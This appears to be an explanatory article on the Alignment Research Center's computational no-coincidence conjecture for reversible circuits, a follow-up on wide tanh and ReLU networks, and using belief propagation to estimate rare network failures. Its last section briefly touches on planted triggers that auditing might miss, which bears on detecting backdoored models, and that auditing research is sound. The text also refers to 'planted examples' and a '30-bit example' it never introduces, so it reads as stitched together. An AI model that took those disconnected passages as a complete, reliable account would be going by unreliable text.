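The belief that explanations exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which every output comes from exactly one input.

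The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The chance that none does is therefore about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ),

which is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ for n = 10. Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into ones.

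The conjecture is that a fast algorithm can check explanations of P. The algorithm must accept a reasonably short explanation for every circuit with property P, but none for 99% of random circuits. An accepted explanation doesn't have to prove P. If a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest, the chance of P rises to about 37%, so the algorithm has to accept this structure as an explanation even for circuits where P is false.

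If the 99% in the conjecture were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every unsolvable puzzle of a certain kind has a short proof that it has no solution. Most computer scientists doubt this. The follow-up post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation of the conjecture.

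In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for neural networks that could replace the circuits. Using an approximation for very wide networks, they show that a random network gives nearly independent outputs on different inputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies, but ReLU does not unless one subtracts a constant from it.

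Their argument is based on how the correlation between two inputs changes from layer to layer. With ReLU, two uncorrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and it keeps rising towards 1. With the shifted ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.43 and then 0.36, and continues towards 0. A deep random ReLU network may therefore have a surprising property just because it produces similar outputs for most inputs.

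Dunbar and Aaronson then state a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, and take no position on whether it is true. The property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s gives an output that is negative in every position. This property does not seem rare enough. Each input gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected number of such inputs is exactly one, and if the outputs for different inputs were independent, about 37% of random networks would have none. The checker could not then reject 99% of networks. Using n/2 outputs would fix this, because the expected number would rise to 2^(n/2).

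The theorem for neural networks also guarantees less independence than the result for random reversible circuits. For networks of practical size, the remaining dependence shrinks only as a power of the width, while for the circuits it shrinks exponentially. The theorem also assumes random weights and a few fixed inputs, whereas an auditor studies a network with fixed weights on random inputs.

Proving the conjecture would support the assumption that explanations exist, but it would not show how to find them or turn them into probabilities. A refutation would be more immediately informative. The Alignment Research Center says it might in that case lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

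### What message passing could do about it

The planted examples suggest starting belief propagation from known failures. If red teaming or importance sampling finds a failing input, an auditor could use it to set the initial messages. In the 30-bit example, messages that gave each bit a 70% chance of its correct value were enough. Belief propagation would then estimate the probability of the whole group of failures around that input, which a search alone cannot do. But this does not help with failures that nobody has found.

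If different starting points lead to fixed points that describe separate groups of failing inputs, the auditor can add their Bethe estimates. For example, if a uniform start gives 10⁻¹² and a start from a known failure gives 10⁻⁸, the total is about 10⁻⁸. Such a sum counts some failures twice if the groups overlap, and it leaves out any group not described by one of the fixed points found.

Passing messages between larger groups of variables, as in generalised belief propagation, corrects the errors caused by loops inside each group. This should work for small sets of neurons that respond to the same feature, but it works poorly when a dependence involves many variables. If one parity condition follows from 20 others, a group must include all 21 conditions to capture the dependence, and the number of settings doubles with each extra bit. Using an explanation that identifies the dependence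 would take much less computation.

Message passing could also estimate a network's failure probability throughout training. The Alignment Research Center suggests updating the estimator's advice after every gradient step. The natural equivalent for message passing would be to start each calculation from the previous step's messages. This should work while the failing inputs change gradually. But a new group of failing inputs could appear far from the old ones, as with a planted trigger, and the old messages would contain no information about it.
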